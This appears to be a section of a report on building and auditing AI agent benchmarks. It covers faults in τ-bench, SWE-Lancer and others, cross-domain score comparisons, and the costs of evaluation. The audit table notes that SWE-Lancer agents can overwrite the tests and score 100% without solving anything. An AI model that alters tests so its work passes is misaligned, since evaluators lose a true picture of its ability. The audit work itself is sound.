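Ndzomga tried to reduce evaluation costs by using only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents had passed, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish better agents from worse ones. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents. The method needs results from earlier agents, so it can't reduce the cost of the first evaluation in a new domain, but it could make later ones much cheaper if people have to rate every result.

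### What audits found in finished benchmarks

The budget for reviewing checks is four times the budget for writing requests, because audits suggest that many published benchmarks needed more review than they got.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass without the ability under test or fail despite having it. The scoring could misjudge the result in seven of the ten. The table shows some of the faults the paper measured.

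| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Customer service | Some requests are impossible, and doing nothing passes them | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | The test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
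| OSWorld, browser tasks | Using a computer | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking websites | A command in a log counted as a successful attack | 32.5 points too high |

The airline result is the most relevant to booking. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35 percent, less than an agent that did nothing. Only 6 percent of τ-bench's shop tasks were impossible, so the same fault had much less effect there. An evaluator who saw an agent score higher on the airline tasks than on the shop tasks might have mistaken the effect of this fault for skill at travel tasks.

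Other τ-bench tasks had wrong answer keys. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the key requires the agent to exchange a product for an identical one, although the shop's policy requires a different version. In another, the key requires the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer does not want to do. An agent that followed the policy would therefore fail. Some requests were also ambiguous, such as "pay with the credit card" from a customer with several cards.

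The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, built by Kapoor and colleagues, now lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks on its *Benchmark* page, including wrong passenger details and dates that have already passed. If a perfect agent failed all 24, it would score 52 percent. In practice, agents pass some faulty tasks, so the distortion varies between agents and no single correction can remove it.

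The Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses only the other 26 tasks for its main results, and the top agent in its table scores 83.1 percent on them. A score of 83 percent on a single run of 26 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points, so dropping the faulty tasks makes the scores fairer but less precise. At the same fault rate, an evaluator who wanted 50 sound tasks would have to write about 96, or find and repair the faults.

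Repairs have continued through several versions. The developers of the successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), simulated each task, had reviewers step in when a temporary error would have ended the conversation early, and then refined the instructions. Sierra's *tau2-bench* page lists more than 75 further fixes for the next version, τ³-bench, based on the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. These correct problems such as wrong expected actions and impossible constraints in the airline, retail and banking tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, τ³-bench dates from March 2026, almost two years after the original.

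Even translating finished tasks introduces new errors. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports 2,894 approved corrections. One Vietnamese translation had turned "agent" into "travel agent", a minor error. Changing "gift card" to "credit card" is worse, because an agent that follows the translated request will charge the wrong account.

None of these audits reports its hours, so the claim that validation takes longer than writing is an inference from the work involved. One person can write a request in half an hour. To validate it, someone has to work out every acceptable result, run several agents, read the failures to see whether the agent or the checker was wrong, and repeat part of this after each repair. GDPval tasks needed an average of five reviews each, and raters still considered about 8 percent of them underspecified.

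Cuadron and colleagues separated actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only look something up. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96 percent, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19 percent. The scoring partly explains this gap, because τ-bench mainly checks the final state of the database, which lookups cannot alter. But a wrong payment also matters more to a customer than an unnecessary search, so it makes sense to review the checks on purchases and cancellations first.

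### The case for sharing, and how scores travel

Sharing methods across domains has clear advantages. Kapoor and colleagues' software saved weeks of work, and a common procedure lets evaluators learn from mistakes in the previous domain. For example, an agent that does nothing is as useful for testing a grocery benchmark as an airline one. Sharing scores is harder to justify because the same score may mean something different in another domain.

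*PIPA* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposed five common measures for agents that plan with tools, in a system later renamed AURA. Four of them assess whether the agent's intermediate steps match the request, how efficiently it uses its tools, whether the information it presents is relevant, and whether it follows the company's policies. The fifth is task completion, which each benchmark checks in its own way. The four shared measures save work on rubrics, but each domain still needs its own test of success.

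The researchers applied the measures to TravelPlanner's travel-planning tasks and τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. The table shows four of the nine models, all now old. Each cell gives the average of the five measures, followed by the share of tasks completed.

| Model | Travel planning | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 / 1% | 0.79 / 46% | 0.81 / 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 / 1% | 0.70 / 42% | 0.74 / 54% |
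| Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0% | 0.56 / 26% | 0.54 / 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.40 / 0% | 0.44 / 28% | 0.35 / 5% |

An agent with an average score of about 0.5 can complete almost no tasks, as in travel planning, or about a quarter of them, as in the airline domain. These averages are therefore not comparable across domains, and a single passing mark would not suit all of them.

Across all nine models, the rank correlation is 0.96 between the airline and shop averages, but only 0.36 between the airline average and travel planning. The lower figure is imprecise with so few models. Still, the models' rankings were more similar on two customer-service tests about different subjects than on two tests about travel. Holding a conversation under company rules and writing an itinerary from a single request evidently require different abilities, so an evaluator should not assume that a ranking carries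 over from one test to another because both cover the same subject.

The rank correlation between the airline and the shop was only 0.38 for task completion alone. The impossible tasks may explain part of this. Mixtral's completion rates of 28 and 5 percent are not far from the 38 and 6 percent that an agent would get by doing nothing.

Kim and colleagues also asked 16 graduate students which of two conversations they found more satisfying. The students tended to prefer the agent with the higher average when both completed equally many tasks, and they preferred the agent that completed more tasks when the averages were equal. So the extra measures probably capture something people notice. But each result comes from one pair of agents in one domain, and the students read conversations with a simulated user, which departed from its instructions in 11 of the 50 airline conversations the researchers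 checked.

TED, a framework by Chong and colleagues, simulates users with two templates, one for an expert and one for a non-expert, and the evaluator adds the task. The same templates worked without changes for airline bookings, shop orders and phone tasks such as setting reminders. The judge's checklists are in plain language, so the evaluator doesn't have to write a program to inspect each database.

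Reusing the expert and non-expert user templates saves writing, but they are not equally demanding in every domain. Switching from the expert to the non-expert lowered six models' average progress by about 11 points on the easy airline tasks and by 2.5 points on the phone tasks. Even Mistral Nemo, which fell to last place on the airline tasks, lost only one point on the phone tasks. The easy airline set seems to contain only about five tasks, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a forgotten price limit can change which flight the agent books, while a forgotten detail in a reminder may require only one more question. Insurance would probably need its own non-expert template, since a customer may not know that the policy covers a loss at all.

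Chong and colleagues also took their checklist items from the answer keys of existing benchmarks. This makes the checklists quick to produce, but any mistake in a key carries over to the checklist, and someone first had to pay for the keys.

A language model could draft the rubrics instead. If a specialist needs three minutes to write a criterion and one to review a model's version, 2,000 criteria would take about 33 hours instead of 100, which saves about $6,700 at $100 an hour. The model can suggest obvious criteria, such as groceries arriving within the chosen delivery slot, but the preference records are still needed to show how much a particular shopper minds a substitute. A reviewer who sees only the model's list may also miss criteria that it left out.

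To test for this, the evaluator can have specialists write rubrics for 30 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the model's versions, then score the same agent runs with both sets. If the two sets rank the agents differently, the saving doesn't justify using the model's rubrics. OpenAI gave models a similarly limited role in GDPval, where they flagged possible problems in each task and experts made the final decisions.

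Other evidence suggests that a score validated in one setting may not mean the same in another. Walker and colleagues warned in 1997 against applying PARADISE's weights to new tasks without testing them. In the customer-service study by Bodhwani and colleagues, satisfactory ratings coincided with failure far more often at the airline than at the shop. Ndzomga found that, even within one benchmark, small sets of tasks were much worse at predicting full scores for agents built on unfamiliar software. They still ranked about 90 percent of pairs of agents correctly, so the rankings held up better than the scores, but all of those rankings were for the same kind of work.

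### When a new domain needs its own evaluation

Every new domain needs its own state checks and hard constraints, because a travel test would not show that a grocery agent ignored a nut allergy or that a claims agent missed a filing deadline. It is unclear whether new preference records and hundreds of human comparisons are also worth paying for in each domain.

A small pilot can help answer it. The evaluator runs both agents on 50 requests from the new domain and has three people compare each pair of results, which costs $1,250 at the earlier rates. Suppose people prefer the winner of the travel evaluation in 27 of the 50 pairs. If the evaluator started with no view about which agent was better at the new work, there is still about a 29 percent chance that the travel winner is worse at it.

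A full evaluation is worth considering when:

chance of picking the worse agent × loss per task × number of tasks > cost of the evaluation

For groceries, suppose the worse agent costs shoppers an extra $1 per order, and the company expects 100,000 orders before it next changes agents. The expected loss is 0.29 × $1 × 100,000 = $29,000, well below the $100,300 cost of a new evaluation. The company should use the agent that won the travel evaluation, keep the new safety checks, and watch for complaints and edited orders.

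For insurance, suppose the worse agent costs customers $100 per claim and the company expects 5,000 claims. The expected loss is $145,000, so a new evaluation at $100,300 would be worth considering. But if each comparison takes a specialist as long as GDPval's did, the full evaluation would cost about $283,000, which is more than the expected loss. The company could instead aim to detect a 60 percent preference, which needs 194 pairs and lowers the cost to about $131,000. That is still a close call, because even a full evaluation can pick the wrong agent, so $145,000 is the most it could be expected to save.
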